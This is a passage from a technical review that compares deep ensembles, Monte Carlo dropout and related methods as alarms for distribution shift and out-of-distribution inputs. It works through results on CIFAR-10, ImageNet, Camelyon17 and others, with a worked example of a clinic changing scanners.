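| Monte Carlo dropout | Corrupted | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.449 | 0.088 |
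| Monte Carlo dropout | House numbers | – | – | 0.608 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | Ordinary | 0.952 | 0.007 | 0.136 | 0.037 |
| Deep ensemble | Corrupted | 0.575 | 0.206 | 0.593 | 0.176 |
| Deep ensemble | House numbers | – | – | 0.829 | 0.277 |
| BatchEnsemble | Ordinary | 0.938 | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| BatchEnsemble | Corrupted | 0.547 | 0.308 | 0.400 | 0.008 |
| BatchEnsemble | House numbers | – | – | 0.495 | 0.010 |

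The deep ensemble's mutual information rose from 0.037 on ordinary photographs to 0.176 on corrupted ones and 0.277 on house numbers. Dropout's was about half as high on each set, and BatchEnsemble's stayed close to zero, but both rose in the same order. Zamyatin and colleagues trained the network without dropout and turned dropout on only for testing, so Gal and Ghahramani's variational argument doesn't apply to the dropout result. Turning it on at test time reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs only slightly.

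### One network's entropy rises about as much

Under corruption, the single network's entropy rose about 4.5-fold and the deep ensemble's mutual information (the disagreement among its members) about 4.8-fold. That difference is within the margin of error, since the 95% confidence interval for the single network's entropy extends 8% either way. On house numbers the increases were 6.6-fold and 7.5-fold, with a wider interval of 20%. One network would therefore have shown an engineer nearly the same proportional rise for a quarter of the computation. To test whether disagreement is the better signal, researchers have to compare inputs with equal average uncertainty.

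Most of the rise in the ensemble's predictive entropy came from individual members becoming less certain, rather than from disagreement between them. Predictive entropy rose by 0.457 from ordinary to corrupted photographs, and disagreement, measured by mutual information, accounts for 0.139 of that, or 30%. The rest is the rise in average member entropy (predictive entropy minus mutual information), from 0.099 to 0.417. On ordinary photographs, the members were also less certain than the single network (0.099 against 0.073), even though a member is supposed to be the same kind of network. Some difference in training may therefore explain part of the ensemble's higher entropy.

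The proportional rise is a poor guide to how well an alarm would work, because the rise must stand out from normal variation. BatchEnsemble's mutual information rose about fourfold, from 0.002 to 0.008, which could be enough if the value hardly varies across ordinary photographs. Zamyatin and colleagues' confidence intervals don't show how much it varies, because they describe variation between training runs, not between photographs.

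Wang and colleagues made the comparison using photographs of six types of ship. They corrupted the photographs with noise, frost, low contrast and combinations of these and other effects, then ranked clean and corrupted photographs by mutual information. The AUROC was 0.88 for a deep ensemble of five, 0.87 for BatchEnsemble, 0.76 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.67 for a variational method that gives every weight its own Gaussian. The predictions of BatchEnsemble's members may have differed more here than in Zamyatin and colleagues' experiment, because the networks and training were different. Still, its AUROC suggests that an ensemble that uses fewer computing resources can separate corrupted photographs from clean ones almost as well as a full ensemble.

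### Confidence falls by less than accuracy

The ensemble's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5% under corruption, and its ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.206. ECE alone doesn't show whether a classifier is too confident or not confident enough. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, therefore used a signed version that keeps the direction of the error:

signed ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N)(accuracy_b − confidence_b)

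Here n_b is the number of predictions in bucket b, and N is the total. Because the buckets cover all the predictions, the sum is overall accuracy minus average confidence. A negative value means overconfidence. In the invented scanner example, signed ECE on the new scanner would be 0.74 − 0.88 = −0.14, the same size as the ordinary ECE because the classifier was overconfident in both buckets. The two can differ in size when overconfidence in one bucket cancels underconfidence in another, but Seligmann and colleagues found that they were usually very close. Most of their models were either overconfident or underconfident on nearly all predictions.

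If the classifiers in the CIFAR-10 experiment were overconfident throughout, adding ECE to accuracy gives their average confidence. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy and confidence fell from the ordinary to the corrupted photographs.

| Method | Fall in accuracy | Fall in average confidence | Confidence fall as share of accuracy fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 38.3 | 9.4 | 25% |
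| BatchEnsemble | 39.1 | 11.5 | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 35.8 | 12.8 | 36% |
| Deep ensemble | 37.7 | 17.8 | 47% |

The deep ensemble did best, but its confidence fell by less than half as much as its accuracy. On the corrupted photographs, average confidence overestimated accuracy for both models. The ensemble's average confidence was 78% and its accuracy was 57.5%, while the single network's average confidence was 88% and its accuracy was 56%.

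Uncertainty was too low on the house numbers as well. With ten classes, entropy can reach 2.30 nats. The ensemble averaged 0.829, which is between the entropy of an even split across two classes (0.69) and across three (1.10).

An alarm can work even when uncertainty rises too little. If confidence always fell by half as much as accuracy, an engineer could double the drop in confidence to estimate the drop in accuracy. But the shortfall depends on how the images have changed.

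### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues had already shown how much the shortfall varies, in what became the standard study of uncertainty under shift. They tested classifiers of images, text and advertising clicks, using ensembles of ten networks. They applied 80 distortions (16 types at five levels) to the photographs in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The advertising data were 37 million records from a competition run by Criteo, an advertising company. To imitate categories appearing and disappearing over time, they replaced categorical entries with random ones at successively higher rates.

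The table gives the ECE at the median distortion and at the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distortions exceeded. The last-layer methods apply dropout or variational inference only at the end of the network.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
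| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| Last-layer variational | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.162 |

Every method's calibration worsened as the shift increased. On photographs, the ensemble's advantage was largest on the distortions that harmed calibration most. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.031, higher than dropout's 0.021 and temperature scaling's 0.022. The ensemble's ECE more than tripled between the lower and upper quartiles, so no fixed correction would make its confidence a good estimate of accuracy for every kind of distortion.

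On advertising clicks, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, but it separated clicks from non-clicks better at most levels of shift. It also usually had the best Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Once the random replacement rate passed 60%, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble. Temperature scaling made the single network's probabilities worse.

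Ovadia and colleagues also tried ensembles of up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that five gave most of the benefit. Dropout gained little beyond five passes, and extra samples barely affected the last-layer methods.

Ovadia and colleagues trained a text classifier on ten newsgroup topics, then tested it on posts about ten other topics and on sentences from an unrelated collection. They called the posts on other topics shifted data, although these are really out-of-distribution inputs. Only the ensemble consistently had higher entropy on the unfamiliar topics, and temperature scaling hardly raised entropy there. The last-layer methods gave more confident wrong answers than an ordinary network, especially on the unrelated sentences.

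Ovadia and colleagues wrote that the last-layer methods did worse than a single network on distorted photographs too. But in their appendix's ImageNet results, last-layer dropout had a lower median ECE than the single network (0.071 against 0.102) and a slightly better median Brier score (0.723 against 0.733). Dropout throughout the network had a worse Brier score than either, at 0.754. These results don't cover the last-layer Laplace approximation, VBLL or SNGP, which did well against ensembles on house numbers in later tests.

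The ranking of the methods depended on the task. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, full variational inference gave the best probabilities by a wide margin, despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. It was hard to get working on ImageNet or text, and on ad clicks it performed badly throughout. Ovadia and colleagues warn that results on digits don't predict the ranking on other datasets.

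Even the best method could make many mistakes with high confidence. In a test on DNA sequences, classifiers trained on ten groups of bacteria also received sequences from 60 groups that were not in the training data. The ensemble did best, but its accuracy was below 65% among predictions with at least 90% confidence.

A method's high entropy on unfamiliar inputs is little evidence that it detects them well unless we also know its usual entropy. On images of house numbers, a single CIFAR-10 network with temperature scaling had the highest entropy, ahead of the ensemble, but temperature scaling also raises entropy on ordinary photographs.

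The benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues measures entropy, confidence and calibration, all computed from the averaged prediction. It is strong evidence that averaging several networks gives better probabilities under heavy distortion, but it doesn't measure disagreement between the networks. Citing it to support a mutual-information alarm therefore relies on an inference that the benchmark didn't test.

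### Natural shifts are harder to interpret

Researchers can choose how strong a synthetic corruption is and know exactly what changed, but they can do neither when the shift comes from a new hospital or scanner. Seligmann and colleagues therefore tested Bayesian methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts. One task was to estimate wealth from satellite images. The others were to classify wildlife photographs, satellite images, microscope images of cells, online comments and product reviews.

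Combining several separately trained networks, whether Bayesian or ordinary, generally improved both accuracy and calibration by a significant margin. Five of the six tasks started from pretrained networks, so ensembles can help even when their members share a starting point.

Ensembles failed, however, when Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned large language models. Bayes By Backprop on the last layer, which uses variational inference to learn a mean and a variance for each last-layer weight, was the most accurate method by a large margin. SWAG had the best calibration. Last-layer variational inference had done worse than an ordinary network in Ovadia and colleagues' text test, which used a small network trained from scratch and judged confidence on unfamiliar topics. This suggests that engineers shouldn't assume a ranking of methods for one kind of text classifier holds for another.

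Like the 2019 benchmark, this study evaluates the quality of predictions. Better calibration on new satellite images doesn't show that the ensemble members disagreed more about those images.

The closest match to the London scanner problem is Wang and colleagues' test on Camelyon17, a set of microscope slides of breast lymph nodes from five Dutch medical centres. They trained networks to detect cancer in small sections of slides from three centres that used one manufacturer's scanners, then tested the networks on about 256,000 sections from the other two centres, which used scanners from two other manufacturers.

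Their score measures how well disagreement identifies errors. They discarded the sections with the highest mutual information first, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged that accuracy over all discard rates. If disagreement were unrelated to errors, the score would equal the classifier's accuracy.

| Method | Familiar scanners | New scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.974 | 0.958 |
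| Three cheaper ensembles | 0.972–0.974 | 0.969–0.970 |
| Variational inference | 0.964 | 0.966 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.904 | 0.951 |

The three ensembles that need fewer computing resources, including BatchEnsemble, scored as well as the deep ensemble on familiar scanners and better on new ones. This is unusual because deep ensembles often do best on corrupted photographs. The deep ensemble's disagreement may have been worse at identifying errors on the new scanners, or the ensemble may only have made more errors there, since the score depends on both. Dropout's apparent improvement is unreliable because its training runs varied widely on the familiar scanners. The comparison also doesn't include a single network, so it can't show whether using several members helped.

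The score also doesn't show whether disagreement was higher on the new scanners. The ship pictures give some evidence about natural changes. Wang and colleagues compared their test pictures with ships from two other collections and found an AUROC of 0.92 for the deep ensemble's mutual information, slightly above the 0.88 for corrupted pictures. For dropout, the AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.76 for corrupted pictures. Ordinary differences between collections can therefore raise disagreement at least as much as artificial damage. But Wang and colleagues treated these pictures as OOD inputs, and the other collections used different ship labels, so the test doesn't isolate shifted inputs that still belong to one of the known classes.

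Seligmann and colleagues give a further reason for caution about Camelyon17. In their tests, much of the accuracy loss at unfamiliar hospitals came from batch normalisation, which relies on statistics from the training images. They therefore considered the dataset less useful for comparing Bayesian methods fairly. Wang and colleagues split the hospitals differently, but they used a type of network that normally includes batch normalisation, so their results may have the same problem. A clinic would still want an alarm for such a loss, but it should check the normalisation before concluding that the classifier can't handle the new images.

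### How far to trust the rankings

Published comparisons usually repeat training with different random seeds but keep the same training set. Zamyatin and colleagues' five runs, for example, show how much results vary with the seed, but not how much they would vary with different training photographs. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the training set directly. They drew 50 random training sets at each of several sizes, trained six methods on each set, and tested them all on the same held-out examples.

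The tasks were to predict numbers, such as the strength of concrete. The main score compares the whole predicted distribution with the value that occurred, and lower is better. For method m on training set i, Zhan and colleagues modelled the score as

score = μₘ + γᵢ + noise

where μₘ is the method's true average score and γᵢ accounts for a training set that is easy or hard for every method. The amount of noise can differ between methods. From this model they computed the probability that dropout's true average was better than a deep ensemble's:

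| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete strength | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht hulls | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

Dropout was clearly better on the robot arm data, and the ensemble was clearly better on the yacht hull data. On the building data, dropout was almost certainly better with 50 examples and almost certainly worse with 200. On the concrete data, 200 examples were too few to tell which method was better. No single training size was enough to make the ranking reliable on every dataset.

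A clear difference in averages can also be hard to see in a single experiment. With 50 simulated examples, dropout was almost certainly better on average, but a new experiment of the same size had only a 72% chance of showing it ahead. Zhan and colleagues estimate that raising this chance to 80% takes at least 200 examples.

These results don't overturn the benchmark results on photographs. Zhan and colleagues tested small networks with at most 500 training examples and no distribution shift, and they leave open whether classifiers behave the same way. In Jain and Bates's tests, the choice of training data mattered less on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, than on the small skin-lesion dataset.

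Under corruption, the CIFAR-10 ensemble had twice as much mutual information as dropout, with confidence intervals of ±0.005, so a different training set would be unlikely to reverse the order. Their accuracies, 57.5% and 57.8%, were too close to rank even with the same training set. A clinic with a few hundred labelled scans should expect more differences too small to rank the methods. It could repeat the comparison on several random subsets of those scans before adopting an ensemble.

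## Whether disagreement adds to average uncertainty

On heavily corrupted photographs, disagreement in Zamyatin and colleagues' deep ensemble rose almost fivefold, but a single network's entropy rose nearly as much. The ensemble members may disagree because the training data don't constrain their answers on unfamiliar images. Alternatively, corrupted photographs may be harder, which makes each member less certain, and uncertain members tend to disagree even on familiar images.

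Under the first explanation, disagreement provides information about shift that the members' own uncertainty doesn't. This can be tested by checking whether members disagree more on shifted inputs than on normal ones when their average uncertainty is the same.

### Holding average uncertainty fixed

Suppose a clinic runs an ensemble on 100 scans from its old scanner and 100 from its new one. It groups the scans by average member uncertainty, measured by 1 − Σₖ pₖ², and computes the variance score V in each group. The table shows invented results for case A, where the hypothesis is false, and case B, where it is true.

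| Average member uncertainty | Scans, old scanner | Scans, new scanner | Variance, old scanner | Variance, new scanner, case A | Variance, new scanner, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| All scans | 100 | 100 | 0.019 | 0.055 | 0.085 |

Overall variance rises in both cases. In case A, it nearly triples, but only because more of the new scans are in the uncertain group. In that case, an engineer who already knew a scan's average member uncertainty could not use its variance to help tell which scanner produced it. Only the comparison within each row distinguishes the two cases.

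In 2022, Abe and colleagues made this comparison with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The shifted test sets were CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 (the CIFAR-10 classes, but with photographs from ImageNet), ImageNetV2 (a newly collected ImageNet test set) and artificially corrupted photographs. Abe and colleagues call all of these out-of-distribution (OOD), but each photograph still belongs to a class the ensembles were trained on.

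Variance was higher on the shifted photographs, as expected. The researchers then fitted curves predicting variance from average member uncertainty, one for the normal photographs and one for the shifted ones. The curves nearly coincided. In the two main examples, five WideResNets tested on CINIC-10 and five AlexNets tested on ImageNetV2, the area under the two curves differed by about 1%. The distribution of variance at each level of uncertainty was also very similar, and using mutual information instead of variance gave the same result. This is case A, in which disagreement rose because average member uncertainty rose.

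To see whether chance could explain the remaining differences, Abe and colleagues pooled the normal and shifted photographs, shuffled them 100 times and refitted the curves. Many of the original differences were no larger than those from shuffling. In the main text, they describe every difference as either a few percentage points or not statistically significant, but in the appendix they report a few large increases, including one in the variance of a DenseNet-169 ensemble on photographs with the strongest Gaussian noise. They give these increases less weight because the results were inconsistent across networks and datasets, and because they consider natural shifts more informative than synthetic ones. A clinic worried about a failing detector that adds noise to every image might give them more weight.

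Abe and colleagues found that disagreement adds little once an engineer has the average uncertainty of the ensemble's members. This doesn't show that one network is as good as five, because the average draws on the whole ensemble and may be a steadier signal than a single network's uncertainty.

### Variance measures the gain from averaging

If variance doesn't indicate shift in its own right, what does it measure? The Brier score gives an exact answer. Let tₖ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The Brier score of member m on one input is Σₖ (pₘₖ − tₖ)², and lower is better. Splitting each error into the member's distance from the average prediction q and the average's distance from the truth gives

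pₘₖ − tₖ = (pₘₖ − qₖ) + (qₖ − tₖ)

Squaring this produces two squares and a cross term, 2(pₘₖ − qₖ)(qₖ − tₖ). The cross term disappears when we average over the members, because their distances from their own average sum to zero. What remains is

average member Brier score = V + ensemble Brier score

so the average member's Brier score minus the ensemble's equals the variance. (Abe and colleagues' main text has this difference the wrong way round, which would make the variance negative, but the derivation in their appendix ends with the correct sign.)

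For example, suppose two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the first class is correct. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble predicts (0.7, 0.3) and scores 0.18, so averaging the predictions improves the score by 0.08, which is also the variance. If the second class is correct, the members' scores average 1.06 and the ensemble scores 0.98, again a difference of 0.08. Variance therefore measures how much averaging helps on an input, but not whether the ensemble's answer is right.

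### One larger network

Making a single network larger can also improve its predictions. Abe and colleagues tested whether this helps on the same images as ensembling does by comparing an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. The ensemble and the wider network had almost the same accuracy, at 94.26% and 94.28% on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% and 86.26% on CIFAR-10.1. Across images, the correlation between their improvements in Brier score over a single ResNet-18 was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

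Part of this correlation comes from the design of the comparison. Both improvements are measured against the same ResNet-18, so an image on which that network happened to do badly will tend to show a large improvement for both. Abe and colleagues partly address this with control comparisons between two single networks, and between two ensembles, of similar accuracy. A statistical test found no significant difference between these controls and the original comparison. An ensemble's improvements therefore resemble a larger network's about as closely as one large network's resemble another's. Abe and colleagues conclude that variance estimates how much a larger network would improve a prediction.

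Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this for a simpler kind of model. Each model computes a set of random features that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them into a numerical prediction. Each model has more features than training examples, so it can fit the training data exactly. Under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such models makes the same prediction at every input as a single model with infinitely many features.

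If the members' mean prediction is the infinitely wide model's prediction, the variance measures how far a typical member's prediction is from that of the larger model. Dern and colleagues show that this distance generally has no standard Bayesian or frequentist interpretation as uncertainty. Earlier analyses reached a more favourable conclusion by assuming that the random features are Gaussian, which makes the variance proportional to that of a Gaussian process.

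The proof doesn't cover ordinary neural networks, which also learn their features. In Dern and colleagues' experiments on house prices, ensembles of neural networks became more like a single large network as their members grew, but the pattern was weaker than for random-feature models. The theory also doesn't imply that variance stays low on shifted inputs. A small model may differ most from a larger one on unfamiliar inputs.

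### Do ensembles hold up better under shift?

Abe and colleagues also tested whether ensembles lose less accuracy than single networks when the data shift. Earlier researchers had plotted single networks' accuracy on a given shifted set against their accuracy on normal photographs, and found that most networks fell close to a straight line. An unusually robust ensemble would lie above that line. Abe and colleagues used 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks, 78 existing ImageNet networks and others they trained themselves, and found that ensembles lay on the same line as single networks.

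A clinic therefore shouldn't expect an ensemble to lose less accuracy on a new scanner than a single network that was equally accurate on the old one. Ensembles of mixed architectures and the few Monte Carlo dropout models in the comparison also followed the line. The Brier score and log probability gave similar results.

ECE was an exception because a network's ECE on normal photographs barely predicted its ECE on shifted ones, so there was no clear trend line for comparison. On CIFAR-10.1, however, ensembles had some advantage in ECE that their results on normal photographs didn't explain.

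That matters when comparing these results with an earlier experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, which seems to suggest the opposite. They doubled the number of filters in their single CIFAR-10 network and in its dropout version to test whether ensembles were better calibrated only because they had more weights. Under medium to high shift, the ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than the original networks, but the larger networks were not.

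The two findings are compatible. Ovadia and colleagues show that simply enlarging a network may not help under shift, although their larger network was still smaller than the ensemble. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights in most layers, whereas the ensemble had ten times the weights of one network. Abe and colleagues show that when a single network matches an ensemble on normal data, it usually matches it on shifted data too. Neither study shows that a suitable larger network is easy to find, and Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve predictions.

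### Mutual information can do worse than one network

The studies so far used shifted inputs, while Xia and Bouganis used OOD images. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine image collections, including plants and animals, textures, medical images and random noise. The "near" collection contains other ImageNet classes that resemble the training classes. The table shows FPR@95 in per cent, where lower is better, and the mean AUROC.

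| Score | FPR@95, mean of nine | FPR@95, near | FPR@95, plants and animals | AUROC, mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network's entropy | 62.12 | 82.33 | 59.22 | 0.860 |
| One network's energy | 47.71 | 82.57 | 46.18 | 0.886 |
| Predictive entropy | 57.97 | 80.85 | 57.19 | 0.882 |
| Average member entropy | 57.48 | 80.40 | 52.31 | 0.881 |
| Mutual information | 78.84 | 84.18 | 90.05 | 0.835 |
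| Averaged energy | 43.38 | 80.47 | 40.14 | 0.902 |

Mutual information performed worse than a single network's entropy, even though computing it required five networks. Adding it to average member entropy, which gives predictive entropy, hardly changed the mean results and made detection worse on plants and animals.

Xia and Bouganis found a similar pattern to Abe and colleagues. At a given average member entropy, mutual information was similar for normal and OOD photographs, though slightly higher for textures. Mutual information also varied much less than average member entropy, so predictive entropy depended mostly on average member entropy. Many OOD photographs made every member uncertain, which put a low upper limit on mutual information.

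This limit may also explain why mutual information worked much better in Wang and colleagues' tests on ships. If members are nearly certain about normal images, a moderate increase in their uncertainty allows their predictions to differ more, but if they are already fairly uncertain, a further increase can push their predictions towards the same even probabilities. In Xia and Bouganis' experiment, single networks misclassified 19% of normal photographs, so members were probably often uncertain even about normal images. An engineer can't assume that mutual information will rise with shift on a new task just because it did on CIFAR-10.

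### Energy and the case for averaging

The best score in the table doesn't use disagreement at all. Energy combines a network's logits vₖ into one number:

energy = −ln Σₖ exp(vₖ)

Low logits give high energy, which suggests an unfamiliar input. Energy retains information that the softmax removes. Logits of (10, 6) and (2, −2) both give probabilities of 0.982 and 0.018, so their entropy is the same. Their energies are −10.02 and −2.02, so a monitor using energy would treat the second input as much less familiar. Xia and Bouganis calculate the averaged energy by taking the mean of each member's energy.

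One explanation for the benefit of ensembles treats out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as binary classification, with each input either normal or OOD. Each member's entropy or energy score serves as a detector. Because the members are trained separately, their detectors make different errors, and averaging the scores cancels some of these errors, just as averaging class predictions improves ordinary classification.

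Suppose two detectors give a misfiled chest X-ray probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being OOD. Their losses (−ln p) are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. The averaged probability is 0.6, whose loss is 0.511. The loss of an averaged probability can never exceed the average of the separate losses. This doesn't guarantee that averaging will improve FPR@95 or beat the best detector, but the measured results fit the explanation.

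On this account, differences between ensemble members are useful because the members' errors cancel, and a monitor doesn't need to use those differences as its warning score.

The choice of score mattered more than the number of networks. Switching from entropy to energy lowered a single network's mean FPR@95 by 14.4 percentage points, and averaging energy over five networks lowered it by another 4.3. A single network scored by energy also did better than the ensemble scored by predictive entropy.

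But energy did worse than entropy on the near collection. One network's AUROC there was 0.760 with energy and 0.782 with entropy, and entropy also did better with the ensemble. Images from a new mammography scanner resemble the training data more than random noise or photographs of plants do, so the large average benefit may not carry over to them.

*Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Galesso, Bravo and colleagues, 2022) provides a partial check from a different task, in which networks label every pixel in a street scene and the aim is to find pixels that belong to unknown objects. It compares one network with an ensemble of five, using as scores entropy and the largest logit, which, like energy, retains the overall size of the logits. In one set of real driving scenes, a single DeepLabV3 network had an FPR@95 of 20.6% with entropy and 15.6% with the largest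 logit, while the ensemble had 19.3% and 14.7%. Here too, changing the score helped more than adding networks. In synthetic scenes, however, the largest logit gave a slightly higher FPR@95 than entropy for both the single network and the ensemble.

Galesso and colleagues also built an alternative that needs less computation, with several prediction heads that use different amounts of the surrounding scene. The heads' combined predictions detected unknown objects better than a single network's in most comparisons. In one image, though, the heads disagreed about an ordinary street sign, which caused a false positive and shows that disagreement can result from a familiar object that is hard to label.

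### When confident members contradict each other

Mutual information was the best score on one of Xia and Bouganis' nine collections, ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O's creators chose OOD photographs that a trained ResNet classified with high confidence. A score based on one network's uncertainty should do poorly on these photographs, because the selection removed most of the ones that would have raised the score.

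Xia and Bouganis suggest that these photographs make each ensemble member more confident, which allows more disagreement between them. Researchers had already found a similar effect in machine translation, where disagreement helped to detect inputs that models confidently copied instead of translating.

This is the best case for using disagreement as a separate signal, but the evidence comes from deliberately selected images. Detection was also difficult with the other scores, and the energy score from one network still had an FPR@95 of 74.5%. The result doesn't show how often confident disagreement occurs after an ordinary change of hospital or scanner.

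### Would better Bayesian inference help?

Disagreement does behave as the hypothesis predicts in some models, including the exact Gaussian process that Abe and colleagues used as an ideal case. They conclude that the members of a deep ensemble are not true samples from the Bayesian posterior and that the ensemble is a biased approximation of it. This suggests that a better approximation could make disagreement useful as a warning.

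*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles perform exact posterior averaging if we view them as empirical Bayes, which uses the data both to choose the prior and to update it. But even if this is right, exact averaging doesn't ensure that the members disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show that correct Bayesian inference can fail to warn of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose there are only two possible functions, g and h, which give different answers everywhere, and the data come from g. Once enough data have ruled out h, no uncertainty about the function remains, so the model is certain everywhere, including far from any data.

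Whether uncertainty grows away from the data therefore depends on the prior, meaning which functions the model considers plausible before training. Abe and colleagues' Gaussian process had a favourable prior, based on the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which connects inputs by distance, as SNGP's last layer does. The variance starts at the same value everywhere, and each training example reduces it nearby. If the starting variance is 1 and there is a single noise-free example, the variance in the process with kernel exp(−d²/2) is

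1 − exp(−d²)

at distance d. It is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of 1, and almost 1 at a distance of 3.

In the limit of infinitely many hidden units, a Bayesian neural network becomes a Gaussian process, so D'Angelo and Henning could study its uncertainty without approximations. Before a ReLU network has seen any data, its variance depends on the size of the input, so a dark image with low pixel values starts with less variance than a bright one. The prior covariance between two inputs also doesn't track the distance between them. On points from two clusters, the ReLU network's uncertainty matched the location of the data less well than the RBF kernel's did. Networks of ordinary width behaved similarly when the researchers sampled their weights with a slow but accurate method.

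They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. In one comparison, the network was much more uncertain about a familiar digit than about a picture of clothing. This compares only two extreme cases, so it doesn't establish a detection rate. But the inference was already exact, so better inference could not have corrected the result.

A prior that makes the model uncertain everywhere outside the data can make its predictions worse. D'Angelo and Henning give the example of data that follow a repeating pattern. A model with an RBF prior becomes uncertain beyond the data, while one with a prior for repeating functions continues the pattern confidently. The second model predicted held-out data better, with a mean squared error of 0.014 against 0.029. If the pattern continues beyond the training range, the second model's confidence is also justified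 there.

The same conflict arises in monitoring. If a model gave high uncertainty on every unfamiliar image, monitoring would catch more failures, but it would also raise false alarms for a mammogram classifier whose predictions correctly stay the same when the scanner changes.

### Transformers and pretrained networks

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks trained from scratch. Engineers now often start from a pretrained transformer instead, which could change the relation between disagreement and average uncertainty. According to *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to reach the same region of good solutions, which can leave too little diversity for an ensemble to be worthwhile. Such ensembles may also have less disagreement to use as a warning.

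*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) introduces Hydra Ensembles, which create members by removing different attention heads from a transformer. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the best version had an average accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 57.1% for a full deep ensemble, and slightly higher accuracy at the strongest corruption level (36.8% against 36.0%). Brier scores were also similar. These results show that an ensemble that needs less computation can predict well under shift, but not whether its members disagree more than their average uncertainty would suggest.

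Some evidence suggests that more varied members can help detection. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) describes ensembles of last layers on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a small language model. The networks learned five newsgroup topics and were then tested on posts about five others and on text with its words in random order. Forcing the last layers' weights to point in different directions raised a measure of weight diversity from 0.212 to 0.909 without reducing accuracy. It also improved detection of both kinds of OOD text with every score tested. However, another training objective that had helped with images didn't help with these text features, which suggests that the frozen model's features limit the benefit.

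None of these three studies compared disagreement on normal and shifted inputs at the same average uncertainty, so they don't show whether Abe and colleagues' result holds for transformers. The DistilBERT experiment shows that diversity can improve a detector, but the improvement could come from errors cancelling, as Xia and Bouganis propose, even if disagreement is not a separate indicator of shift.

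### What an alarm can use

An alarm can respond to a rise in disagreement without identifying the cause. In case A of the invented scanner example, average variance rises from 0.019 to 0.055, so an engineer could set a threshold between them. But average member uncertainty also rises, from 0.12 to 0.20. If every scan in a table row has exactly the values shown, each increase equals 1.33 standard deviations of that score on old scans, so the two alarms would work equally well. In practice, variance also differs between scans with the same average uncertainty, and in case A that extra variation would only make the variance alarm noisier.

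A clinic should therefore compare an ensemble alarm with one based on a single network's entropy or energy, rather than with no alarm. It should set both to the same false-alarm rate and see which detects more drops in accuracy. To learn whether disagreement itself helps, it also needs to compare the ensemble's mutual information with the average entropy and average energy of the same networks.

Averaging over many scans may reduce the ensemble's advantage. Combining five networks can cancel one network's mistake on a single scan, but in a batch of several hundred, many of one network's unrelated mistakes cancel without an ensemble. Additional networks would still help if one network happened to be insensitive to the new scanner on nearly every image, since a larger batch can't correct that.

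A clinic that already runs several networks could monitor disagreement separately with little extra work. It would first record how much disagreement is normal at each level of average uncertainty, then look for scans with more disagreement than that. Abe and colleagues' results suggest that this adjusted score would barely respond to most natural shifts. It may be most useful for finding scans on which the networks make conflicting predictions with high confidence, so that a person can review them.

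## When members agree and are wrong

An ensemble gives no warning when its members confidently choose the same wrong class. This can happen because the correct answer has changed, because every member relies on the same misleading cue, or because the members are too alike to disagree.

### The correct answer changes

In concept shift, the correct labels change while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Every score in the earlier sections is a fixed function of the input, apart from random draws that don't depend on the label, so the distribution of scores stays the same too. An alarm based on those scores therefore sounds exactly as often after the change as before it, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

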